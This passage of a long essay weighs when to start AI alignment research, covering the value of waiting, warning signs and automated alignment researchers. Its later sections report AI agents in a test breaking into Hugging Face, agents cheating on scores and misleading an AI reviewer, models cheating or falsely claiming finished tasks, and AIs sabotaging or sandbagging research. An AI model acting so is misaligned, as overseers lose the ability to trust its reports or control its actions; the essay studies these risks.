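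He thought that work on growth or on finding a better direction could plausibly produce ten times as much value. If that factor and the "less than a tenth" for specific research are both relative to the same later research, an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth at least a hundred hours of specific research. Both numbers are guesses, but even a much smaller ratio would be a strong reason to recruit first.

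Ord allowed for some direct research early on. People may need it to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts matter. Early results can also give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, and it is hard to raise money or keep a movement together if everything stays abstract for years. In all these cases, the early research is valuable mainly because it helps later work. He also mentioned serial depth, meaning that some research may need a long sequence of steps, but he was less certain of this than of anything else in the essay.

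### What waiting is worth

Economists argue that keeping a choice open has value in itself when the decision is hard to undo and people will learn something relevant before they have to make it. The value of waiting is how much better the best plan that waits for the information does than the best plan that commits now.

Suppose a charity has enough money for 100 researcher-years. Dangerous AI will have one of two designs, each equally likely, and research on one is useless for the other. If the charity spends everything now, it has to guess the design, so it can expect 50 useful researcher-years. If it invests the money until the design is clear, it can pay for 150, all of them useful, unless the AI arrives first. With a 20% chance of that, it can expect 150 × 0.8 = 120 useful researcher-years, 70 more than if it spends the money now.

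The table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Useful researcher-years, spending now | Useful researcher-years, waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 120 |
| The AI has a 70% chance of arriving first | 50 | 45 |
| 80% of the early research applies to both designs | 90 | 120 |
| Only 50 researcher-years are available later | 50 | 40 |
| Nobody learns the design unless someone studies it | 50 | 60 |

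Waiting is most valuable when the information will come in time and the resources can be saved until then. Alexander's reply about broad classes of minds corresponds to the third row. It closes more than half the gap, but the charity should still wait unless the AI has more than a 40% chance of arriving first. If Ord's "less than a tenth" is right, spending now is worth under 10 researcher-years, and that chance would have to be above 93% for spending now to be the better choice.

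The fourth row is close to an objection Wei Dai made in the comments. He argued that a funder can save money for later, but a researcher who doesn't work on alignment today doesn't give the field an extra researcher in ten years. He also expected plenty of money to be available once the danger was clearer, so a funder's savings would only add to a large pool. Hanson answered that there is nothing to discuss unless people can move something from now to later.

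In the last row, the best plan is to do a little now. Suppose 10 researcher-years are enough to discover the design. The charity spends those immediately and invests the rest, which grows to 135 researcher-years. With a 20% chance of the AI arriving first, it can expect 108 useful researcher-years, compared with 60 if it only waits. This calculation supports Ord's exception for research that shows people where to focus, as well as hiring a couple of bright people.

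The example also treats every useful researcher-year as equally valuable. Ord added a note to his essay describing Cotton-Barratt's argument that this is wrong. If AI comes soon, few people will have worked on alignment by then, so each extra person makes more difference.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI comes early, when the field has done only 10 researcher-years of work, and a 95% chance that it comes late, after 1,000. If every doubling of the total adds the same amount to the chance of success, an extra researcher-year is worth about 100 in the early case for every 1 it is worth in the late case. An extra researcher-year now counts in both cases, so its expected value is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1, or about 6. One saved for later counts only in the late case, so its expected value is 0.95.

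The nearsightedness discount should be smaller if AI comes early, because people today are then already close to it and can see it fairly well. With a discount of one half in the early case and nine tenths in the late one, the researcher-year now is worth about 2.6, and starting now is better. A tenfold discount in both cases would cut its value from 6 to 0.6 and make waiting better.

### From 2014 to 2026

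In 2014, most of the conditions that make waiting valuable were met. Nobody had built anything like today's language models, and AI developers would reveal the designs through their own work, whether or not alignment researchers were studying them. Ord expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away, so this information would probably arrive in time. People were the hardest resource to save for later, and he wanted to spend the early years getting more of them.

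By 2026 the decade Ord set aside mainly for preparation is over, and his median estimate for the arrival of dangerous AI is 12 years away. Researchers can now do the work that Hanson said required concrete systems, as Leike's team did when it trained its models not to blackmail people in tests. Ng's complaint that he wouldn't know how to work productively no longer applies to this work.

Saving money for later research has also become a worse deal. At a rate that doubles money in 25 years, a dollar grows to about $1.15 in five years. In 2014 there was little chance that five years later would be too late to use it. On Ord's present forecast that chance is about 20%, so the saved dollar is worth 92 cents on average. Research in 2031 would have to be about 9% more useful per dollar than research now to make up the difference.

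Five years of progress could easily make some research more than 9% better, particularly research on systems that nobody has built yet. But much of the remaining information won't arrive just by waiting. While developers will reveal what the next models can do by building them, somebody has to run experiments to learn whether alignment methods keep working as models improve, and those experiments won't happen if everyone waits for the results.

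The best argument for waiting today is that future AI systems may be very different from current models. If LeCun is right that people don't yet have even a hint of the right design, research on language models may become as outdated as advice on locking up punch cards. Yet a completely new design would probably take time to develop, giving researchers some time to study it. If dangerous AI comes within a few years, it will probably resemble the systems people can study now, and there will be little time to do anything other than study them.

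## Will there be a warning in time to start?

Anyone who waits for better information has to decide when to stop waiting. Hanson wanted a few people to keep watch and tell everyone else if AI was getting near. This works only if the watchers see a sign early enough to leave time for the research, and everyone else acts on their warning.

How early depends on D, the time the research takes, and on how long people take to respond. Suppose a sign appears L years before dangerous AI arrives, and people then need r years to agree that it matters, raise money and hire researchers. The research finishes in time only if

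L ≥ r + D

If the research takes ten years and responding to a warning takes two, the warning has to come at least twelve years before AI arrives. Proof that AI was five years away would come seven years too late.

Some routes to AI would give no warning. A person who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 expects to need twenty rolls at the start, and still expects to need twenty just before rolling the 1. Similarly, if AI depended on a single breakthrough that was equally likely every year, the expected wait would stay the same until the breakthrough happened.

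Visible intermediate steps make it easier to start in time. In the earlier model with three steps, each completed at a rate of 9% a year, a ten-year programme that starts immediately has a 94% chance of finishing before AI arrives. The chance falls to 77% if people wait for the first step before starting, and to 41% if they wait for the second. To use the steps as a warning, people have to know how many there are and notice when one is complete.

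### The smoke-filled room

In his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Yudkowsky argued that no sign will serve as a warning to start. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes the ending, where he writes that people who won't act while they feel uncertain will at best act too late to help much, and on average won't act until it is essentially over.

He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. A student who was alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. The psychologists also tested eight groups of three real students. In five of these groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each of the three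 had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, somebody would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³) rather than 38%.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each student tries to seem calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same. He thinks a fire alarm solves this problem by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it, everyone knows that the others hear it, and so on, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. This works even though an alarm is a weaker sign of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire.

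He suggested a way to check whether you are really waiting for evidence. Suppose you think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years, and this feels too uncertain to act on. Now imagine that everyone else gives the same 50% and agrees on what people should do about it. If acting would then feel much easier, uncertainty about the date wasn't what was stopping you.

Yudkowsky thought there would be signs that AGI was approaching but never a clear alarm, because people can always explain an impressive result away. Nobody knows beforehand which impressive tasks have shortcuts, and AI will tend to master those tasks first. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people mostly learned that chess takes less general intelligence than they had assumed. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, more seriously because its methods looked fairly general.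 But he didn't know whether it meant AGI was within ten years, and anyone could argue that Go had turned out to be easy too.

### Wright, Fermi and what experts can see

Yudkowsky also argued that the people closest to an invention often don't see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction. Three years later he oversaw the first self-sustaining one.

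Wilbur Wright told the story himself in a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, and said he had avoided predictions since then. He had made the prediction in 1901, after a disappointing season of glider tests. The brothers then built a wind tunnel, and by the autumn of 1902 they had a glider they could steer and were planning to add an engine. So his prediction was wrong by 48 years, but he had good reason to change his mind about a year before the flight.

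The story about Fermi comes from the recollections of Leó Szilárd, who had patented the chain reaction. Early in 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility. Another physicist, Isidor Rabi, asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if it means that we may die of it. Within weeks, experiments by Fermi, Szilárd and others showed that splitting uranium released the spare neutrons that a chain reaction needs. That August Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely Szilárd's work, warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. This was more than three years before the Chicago reactor and six years before Hiroshima. (Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had later put nuclear power fifty years away, but he admitted that he had lost the source.)

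So a few well-placed people had one to six years' notice, and almost everyone else had none. This supports Yudkowsky's main claim, since six years is too short for a ten-year programme. It gives less support to the idea that even insiders can't tell. Rabi's reply shows that someone can take a 10% chance seriously without waiting for an alarm.

At a conference, Yudkowsky heard a panel of well-known AI researchers mostly agree that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a word like "it" refers to. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too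 large", "it" refers to the trophy. The best systems then scored 50% to 60%.

A much better result came within months, and Yudkowsky thought the panellist might be getting nervous, but the forecast seems to have been right. According to a comment on *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, OpenAI's GPT-2 raised the best score from 63% to 71% in early 2019, at about the time the two years ran out. By the end of 2019, however, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had reported 90%, so the same forecast over three years would probably have been wrong.

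Yudkowsky thought the panel's silence mattered most, because experts who can hardly say what is impossible in two years should not be confident about ten. This goes a little too far. A forecaster can be unsure whether it will rain on Thursday and still be sure that January will be colder than July. But being confident about AGI in this way requires a model of the overall trend, and Yudkowsky suspected that most of the panel had none.

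He also looked at what leading researchers said would convince them that AGI was near: seeing how to build it with their existing tools, no longer finding their own work difficult, or being impressed by an AI's intelligence in the ways that still seemed magical. He thought the first and third would come only at the very end, and that the second would never come because nobody pays an expert to do easy work. Difficulty today is also a poor guide to difficulty later. In 2017 people told him that one student could do in a week almost anything the whole field had been able to do with neural networks about five years before.

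### The demand for a schedule

Yudkowsky argued that someone who says it is too early to prepare for the aliens should have a schedule of what people ought to do and how long before the landing they ought to start. He thought that a person who says this without a schedule is just procrastinating.

He had seen this with MIRI's donors. People who gave one year usually gave again the next, while people who planned to give "next year" often had the same plan a year later. He expected the same from researchers who wanted to put off alignment until people understood AI better, since they could give that reason again after every advance. He advised them to spend a couple of hours every six months working out the best alignment plan they could, and then to publish it, however bad.

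He didn't think a shock would cure the habit. If a country is careless enough to protect everyone's bank accounts with a nine-digit number, he wrote, it won't become competent when a hundred million of those numbers leak. A country that could respond well to the leak would have avoided the mistake in the first place.

The experience with donors is fairly weak evidence that delay itself does harm, because people who put off giving may be less keen to give in the first place. But the demand for a schedule is reasonable whether or not the theory about embarrassment is right. Ord's 2014 order of work would roughly have met that demand, and Hanson's rule about when to build a field came close. Ord and Hanson both needed a forecast they were willing to act on.

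### Do people need an alarm?

Katja Grace (2021), who led the 2017 survey of AI researchers, is agnostic about whether AGI will have a fire alarm, but she doubts that people need one. Even real fire alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room despite both the smoke and a ringing fire alarm. She suspects that when alarms do get people out, it is often because they wake people up, the noise is unbearable, or someone in authority will be annoyed with anyone who stays.

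Grace isn't sure that embarrassment explains the experiment either. The students who had stayed said afterwards that they had decided there was no fire. They thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. In an earlier study by the same psychologists, people were slower to respond to an emergency if others knew about it, even when the others couldn't see what they did. Fear of looking silly doesn't easily explain this, though Grace admits that she often feels that fear herself.

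People in groups are also much more likely to help when the danger is obvious. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment by Peter Fischer and colleagues in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who were with someone who appeared to be another participant. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. So people may not need an alarm to act together on AI if they can plainly see that it is dangerous, but they may not see that until very late.

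Grace thinks concern usually grows in small steps. When there might be a fire, for example, one person asks, as if just curious, whether anyone else can smell something. Another says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. As more people become worried, they form a group that others can join without seeming odd. She says people responded to the ozone problem in roughly this way. A few worried people investigated, and in 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain chemicals were depleting the ozone layer. The report seems to have led several countries to ban those chemicals.

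A commenter on Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* saw remarkably little evidence that people coordinate well before a disaster unless something creates common knowledge. The commenter's main counterexample was COVID-19.

The history supports both of them to some extent, since people have sometimes acted without an alarm and sometimes ignored one. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing the chemicals in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. But governments didn't agree on a treaty to limit production until 1987, two years after that report. The World Health Organization gave an official alarm about COVID-19 when it declared an international emergency at the end of January 2020, but many governments still did little until March. Grace's gradual process is a problem for a plan to wait because it may take years, and those years count towards r.

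Her most practical suggestion is that people decide in advance which signs would make them act on AI and what they would do. She takes the idea from fire alarms, where people write the evacuation rules long before there is any smoke, when nobody will think them cowards for it.

### Etzioni's canaries

Etzioni, who had dismissed the threat in 2016, tried to name such signs in February 2020. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of bad air, and proposed four:

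- AI that decides for itself what it needs to learn and how to go about it;
- self-driving cars that drive as well as people;
- AI doctors that can interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues, as well as read scans;
- AI that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

Oren Etzioni thought that after the first warning signs of human-level AI appeared, there would still be "ample time" before it arrived to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. Amazon's assistant Alexa had just failed to help him with a trophy too large for his carry-on bag.

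The *Response* accepts the canaries as signs that human-level AI is close, but questions waiting for them before preparing, since preparation may take many years. It compares Etzioni's plan to funding disease control only once a local epidemic is spreading quickly. In *New article from Oren Etzioni*, Aryeh Englander (2020) similarly noted that people should start worrying much sooner if the gap between the canaries and AGI is short.

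Etzioni never said how long "ample" was. If the job is only to add off-switches, D might be a year or two and his plan could work. If people have to align systems that they can't switch off, the same canaries may come far too late. So he and his critics disagreed about D at least as much as about the signs.

Cremer and Whittlestone (2024), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a more careful way to choose warning signs. They ask experts to name milestones on the way to advanced AI, then work with them to map how the milestones depend on one another. Milestones that many others depend on are natural ones to watch. Such a map addresses Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody has a model of progress, although the experts can still leave out the step that matters.

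Hanson expected another kind of warning. He told AI Impacts that people would see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. He also worried that too much alarm too early would make the public take the danger less seriously once it was real. He had seen earlier AI booms, each with impressive demonstrations, and in 2019 the latest one looked much the same to him. If he was right about that, anyone who had treated an impressive demonstration as the signal to start would have started decades too early.

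### What happened after 2017

Etzioni's fourth warning sign had appeared by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than three years after he proposed it. It is harder to tell whether the others have appeared. For instance, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but people can still argue about whether they drive as well as humans in all conditions.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did many leading researchers. Yudkowsky had expected the heads of major AI groups to keep writing articles until the end about how foolish such worries were. Some did, including LeCun, but many of the most prominent now said the risk should be taken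 seriously.

The warnings of 2026 were more concrete. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation*, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test would be scored. That year, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and some companies paused part of their work.

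The attack is close to what Hanson predicted, because the agents harmed a real company and people found out while they could still stop it. But it is also ambiguous in the way Yudkowsky predicted. Some people will see agents that nobody can reliably control, while others will see a badly secured test that engineers can fix. We can't tell from either interpretation when dangerous AI will arrive.

The letter is a different kind of evidence, because Yudkowsky thought that only people at the leading projects could tell how close those projects were. Over a thousand of those people have now signed a public warning. Still, people who sign such letters are probably more worried than their colleagues, and they can sign without agreeing on a date.

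### Which parts of the prediction held

Yudkowsky was right that there would be no agreed sign of when AGI will arrive. Nearly four years after ChatGPT, the medians in the forecasts above still range from around 2030 to 2050. Some people now disagree about whether AGI is already here. In September 2026 the newspaper *Expansión* reported, under the headline "AGI has arrived", that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that OpenAI's Astra was AGI. Yudkowsky had said that the only alarm would be a running AGI, but people may not agree on whether a running system is AGI.

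He seems to have been wrong about how long people would be embarrassed to talk about AGI. He thought they might not feel free to say it was ten years away until very soon before the end. By 2023 the people building AI were saying publicly that it might kill everyone. That was 15 years ahead if AGI arrives around 2038, but only five if it arrives in 2028, which would make his prediction look better.

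He also wrongly assumed that an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be AGI. ChatGPT seemed smart to many people who talked to it, and most experts think AGI is still to come. So at least one of the signs he expected too late to be useful appeared years before AGI.

People still disagree about whether anyone acted on the signs. The British government founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, so a shock can make an institution start work. OpenAI announced a four-year plan to align superintelligence weeks after the extinction statement, then dissolved the team responsible ten months later. That would hardly have surprised Yudkowsky. Grace could answer that concern grew in steps, as she expected, and that thousands of people now worry openly about AI even though no single event freed them to do so.

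### How much notice the signs gave

The table shows the number of years from each sign to the median date in each of three current forecasts. The forecasts use different definitions of the AI, and the panel's date assumes that AGI arrives this century.

| Sign | If AI arrives in 2030 (Kokotajlo) | In 2038 (Ord) | In 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 8 years | 16 years | 28 years |
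| Extinction statement, 2023 | 7 years | 15 years | 27 years |
| Hugging Face attack and staff letter, 2026 | 4 years | 12 years | 24 years |

A ten-year programme followed by a two-year response takes twelve years. As a warning, ChatGPT came early enough for two of the three dates. The events of 2026 are only just early enough for Ord's date and eight years too late for Kokotajlo's.

These dates are only medians, so the chances of finishing in time are more useful. Suppose a funder had waited for something like ChatGPT and then begun a ten-year programme in January 2023. The programme would finish in January 2033, with about a 74% chance of being in time on Ord's forecast and 37% on Kokotajlo's. If the funder instead waited for the events of 2026 and began in January 2027, the chances would be 57% and 24%, as given earlier. Waiting for the more concrete warning therefore lowers the chance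 by 17 percentage points on Ord's forecast and 13 on Kokotajlo's.

On Ord's forecast, the warnings of 2026 may have come early enough for a five-year project. But a funder who wants a clearer sign would have to expect it soon, because waiting another five years would lower such a project's chance of finishing in time by 22 percentage points, even if the sign came when expected and everyone believed it.

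## Can more people, AI researchers or a slowdown make up for a late start?

If alignment research started too late, adding researchers, human or AI, could shorten the time the research takes (D), and slowing AI development could lengthen the time left (T). How much either would help depends on what kind of work alignment turns out to be.

### What more people can speed up

A construction firm can put several crews on one floor of a skyscraper, but it can't build the tenth floor before the ninth. Ord used skyscrapers in 2014 to explain serial depth, the number of steps in a project that have to follow one another. If those steps take a fixed number of years and people can divide the rest of the work evenly, then

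duration = serial years + parallel person-years ÷ number of researchers

For example, if the research needs 5 years of work that must be done in sequence and 200 person-years that can be divided among people, 20 researchers would need 5 + 200/20 = 15 years, 200 would need 6, and 2,000 would need 5.1. No number of researchers could finish in less than 5 years.

The table shows how many researchers this project needs if AI arrives in exactly 12 years, which is Ord's current median.

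| Start delayed by | Researchers needed |
|---|---|
| No delay | 29 |
| 3 years | 50 |
| 5 years | 100 |
| 6 years | 200 |
| 6.9 years | 2,000 |
| 7 years or more | No number is enough |

Hiring makes up for a five-year delay fairly cheaply, because the project then needs about three and a half times as many people. With longer delays, the number of people needed rises very quickly. Anyone who plans to catch up by hiring therefore needs a good estimate of how long the serial part of the work takes. If it takes 6 years instead of 5, a five-year delay requires 200 people, and a six-year delay is too long to make up by hiring.

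### Resources or time?

In the comments on *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, Hanson doubted that time matters much in itself. He thought that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it. He granted that some problems have "intrinsic clocks", but alignment didn't look to him like one of them. In terms of the formula, he expected alignment to need few serial years, so a late push looked good enough to him.

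One commenter answered that giving scientific fields a thousand times the resources hadn't made them progress a thousand times as fast. This may be because the easy discoveries have gone, because only very talented and motivated people matter, or because researchers in a huge field can't find each other's best work. If the easy discoveries have gone, Hanson could still be right that only the total resources count. But if talent or coordination is the limit, spending a lot of money late will achieve much less than spreading the same money over decades.

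The commenter who compared alignment to general relativity thought that fifty mediocre physicists couldn't have replaced Einstein, and that even fifty physicists as good as him wouldn't have been fifty times as fast. Someone else guessed that a software project's output grows with the logarithm of the number of programmers, so going from 16 programmers to 256 would only double the output.

When a problem needs a single breakthrough, extra people help more if they work in separate teams. A commenter gave the example of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without agreeing on a key first. If each team has a 2% chance of the breakthrough each year, one team takes 50 years on average and ten teams take about five and a half. But even a hundred teams can't finish in five years if every promising idea takes at least ten years to develop.

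Soares argued in 2022 that alignment needs both serial and parallel work. Studying the behaviour of today's models is mostly parallel, because many people can do it at the same time. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial, and in the worst case it takes generations. One generation builds a subtly wrong framework, and the next learns enough from it to find a better one.

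Soares illustrated this with a project of 1,000 person-years, of which 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, losing two years leaves too little time to finish the 25-year pieces, even if somebody else does all the shareable work. He was criticising alignment research that also speeds up AI, but in his example starting two years late would have the same effect.

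The 25 years are an illustration, and nobody has measured the real number. The examples Ord knew from business involved a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how the benefit of an early start compared with the risk of working on the wrong problem. If the serial part of the example above takes only 2 years, 20 people can finish in 12 years, and 40 people can still finish in time if they start five years late. Someone with Ord's view would therefore worry much less about the delay than someone with Soares's.

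Even conceptual work may be faster than Soares fears. A commenter on MIRI's (2024) strategy update estimated that only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches to the core of alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists once spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought light travelled through, because they were committed to absolute rest. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but kept that commitment. Einstein gave it up and published the theory in 1905, along with several other breakthroughs.

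If alignment works that way, it needs more people who disagree with one another. But the example makes conceptual progress look quicker than it was, and researchers can't make a breakthrough arrive by the time they need it. By his own account, Einstein had been puzzling over what it would be like to chase a beam of light since he was sixteen, about ten years before he published special relativity.

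### Waiting for faster researchers

AI systems capable of alignment research might do a year of human work in a week, so perhaps people should leave the research to them.

Astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out a version of this argument for computers in December 1999. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a calculation takes N months on a computer bought today, and its owner waits s months before buying one, it finishes after

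s + N × 2^(−s/18) months

If a calculation would take 41 months on today's computer, the best plan is to wait a year and run it on a new one. The new computer needs 26 months, so the calculation finishes after 38 months, about three months sooner than if it had started immediately. Waiting saves time for any calculation longer than about 26 months (18/ln 2), and the longer the calculation, the longer the best wait. A calculation that would take ten years should start after 40 months and will finish after 66. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the argument and warns that Moore's law, the assumption of steady doubling, is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

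The argument works because the buyer has a fixed budget and buys only once, so anyone who starts today is stuck with a slow computer. But alignment researchers can switch to better tools whenever they appear, and what they have already learned doesn't stop later researchers from working faster.

In this case, waiting makes the calculation finish later. Always running on the newest computer, the ten-year calculation finishes 45 months from today if it starts now, and 58 months from today if it starts after 40 months. Starting 40 months late delays the finish by only 13 months, because the faster computers quickly make up the lost work. So the analogy gives no reason to wait, but it does suggest that a late start may delay the results less than it seems, provided that research keeps getting faster.

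It also assumes that the faster AI researchers will do what people want. People can't leave it to AI systems to work out whether those systems can be trusted, and must do this themselves, at least for the first systems they rely on.

Other problems have to be dealt with early because someone could settle them for good before AI help arrives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of resources in space. A country with a temporary lead in technology could seize so much that nobody would ever catch up. Agreements could prevent this, but only if countries make them far enough in advance, and AI that is brilliant at negotiating would be no use if it arrived after the resources were taken.

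### What automated researchers can do already

The best recent evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

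Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted the result on a forum where the other four could build on it.

The score measured how far the method closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result, using a geometric mean over several tests. A method that closed 40% of the gap on one test and 90% on another would score √(0.4 × 0.9), or 60%. If it made no progress on one test, it would score zero, however well it did on the other. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

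The agents' best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, whereas the researchers earned $150.

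The comparison favours the agents more than it seems to, because they could test about 150 methods per problem and keep the best, while the people couldn't test anything. A fairer comparison would have let the people see their first results and try again. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison either. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

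In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated behaviour test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 had been working to improve the score on that same test, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

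The monitors confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of those agents resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the AI reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from a confirmed cheat. We don't know how many cheats the monitors missed, and a model that tried harder to hide its cheating would be more difficult to catch.

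A late start may not matter much for problems that people can already measure, because agents can do in two days what might have taken a human team months. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on problems that appear only when a model works for days on end, since each experiment would take much longer. They also point out that agents have nothing to improve if nobody has written a test for the problem.

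### Whether people can check the results

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a score improved, as in the experiments with Claude. In normal science, they check whether the evidence fits a hypothesis or a proof holds. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they mostly have to think the work through, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record there much weaker. He expects alignment to need some conceptual research too.

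He still thinks automating the research is the best available route, because it should be easier to build a trustworthy AI researcher than an aligned superintelligence. People who could align a superintelligence could build the AI researcher first and then have its help. He also expects that any AI capable of escaping human control could do alignment research as well as the best people. So there will probably be a period when somebody has an AI that can do this research and hasn't yet lost control of it. If AI researchers work twenty times as fast as people, they could do ten years' worth of human thinking in six months of that period.

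AIs that do alignment research might not make up for a late start. An AI that wants power could sabotage the research or deliberately do worse than it can. An honest one might still lack good examples to learn from, since alignment is a young field. Carlsmith would start with experiments, because their results are easier to check, and have AI run a huge number of them to find ways to check other alignment research. However, he doubts that AI assistance can always make up for an evaluator's lack of expertise. For example, it's hard to imagine AI help enabling an average online worker to judge a new result in string theory.

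In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that the plan could fail even if no AI is plotting anything. They worry about research that looks convincing but contains mistakes nobody notices. Training an AI to produce work that people approve of removes the mistakes people can see, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones they can't. The AI may also make mistakes that no person would think of. For example, it might save a test for hidden plotting in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model.

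Many studies may also share one flaw. If three independent studies each have a 10% chance of concluding that a dangerous system is safe, the chance that all three do so is 0.1%. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as 10%. Copies of one AI system are particularly likely to share assumptions because they were trained on the same data, so a thousand of their studies might provide little more evidence than one.

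Current models already give some cause for concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports on coding tasks that are impossible to do honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of them, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. This dishonesty is fairly easy to catch because somebody knows the task is impossible, but nobody will know that about an open question in alignment.

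Physicists also made mistakes for decades before correcting them, as they did with the ether. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake if it leads someone to release a dangerous system. I think this is the strongest objection to relying on AI researchers, because it applies even if they are fast, cheap and well-meaning.

AI developers will use automated researchers too, and may get more out of them than alignment researchers do. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that work on AI's abilities may be easier to automate, because developers can judge it by revenue and can usually recover from a failure and try again. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away and alignment research needs six, which leaves four years to spare. If automation makes AI development ten times as fast and alignment research three times as fast,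 the AI arrives in one year and the alignment research takes two, so it finishes a year late.

### AI researchers have to wait too

Some research steps have to be done one after another, even when the researchers are AI systems. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines a factory that makes robots. However many engineers it hires, they can't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

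AI research has similar delays. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run much shorter. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AI researchers should find this easier than people do, because new copies can start with everything the old ones know. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time gain from this.

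Copies also tend to think alike. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. The experiments with Claude showed some signs of this, with 98% of the methods for reducing flattery using the same basic approach. Sharing results on a forum seemed to help the agents. Without it, their score on that problem fell from about 23% to 17%, although each figure comes from a single run.

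The advantage of AI researchers over extra people is that they can think faster. In the first example, no number of ordinary researchers could finish in under five years. If three of those years are thinking and two are experiments, researchers who think ten times as fast need 0.3 + 2 = 2.3 years, plus the time the shared work takes. After that, only faster experiments would help.

The same limits apply to the people and systems building more capable AI, which are the main focus of Trammell's paper. If he is right, the final period before superintelligence could last longer than many forecasts assume, giving alignment researchers more time. But nobody has measured how strong the limits are. Trammell suggests testing this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

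### What a slowdown adds

If AI development slows enough to delay dangerous AI by p years, research that starts s years late is in time if

T + p ≥ s + D

A five-year slowdown makes up for a five-year delay if alignment research continues at full speed. But researchers might lose access to the latest models, and if they then work at half speed, each year of slowdown makes up for only six months of delay.

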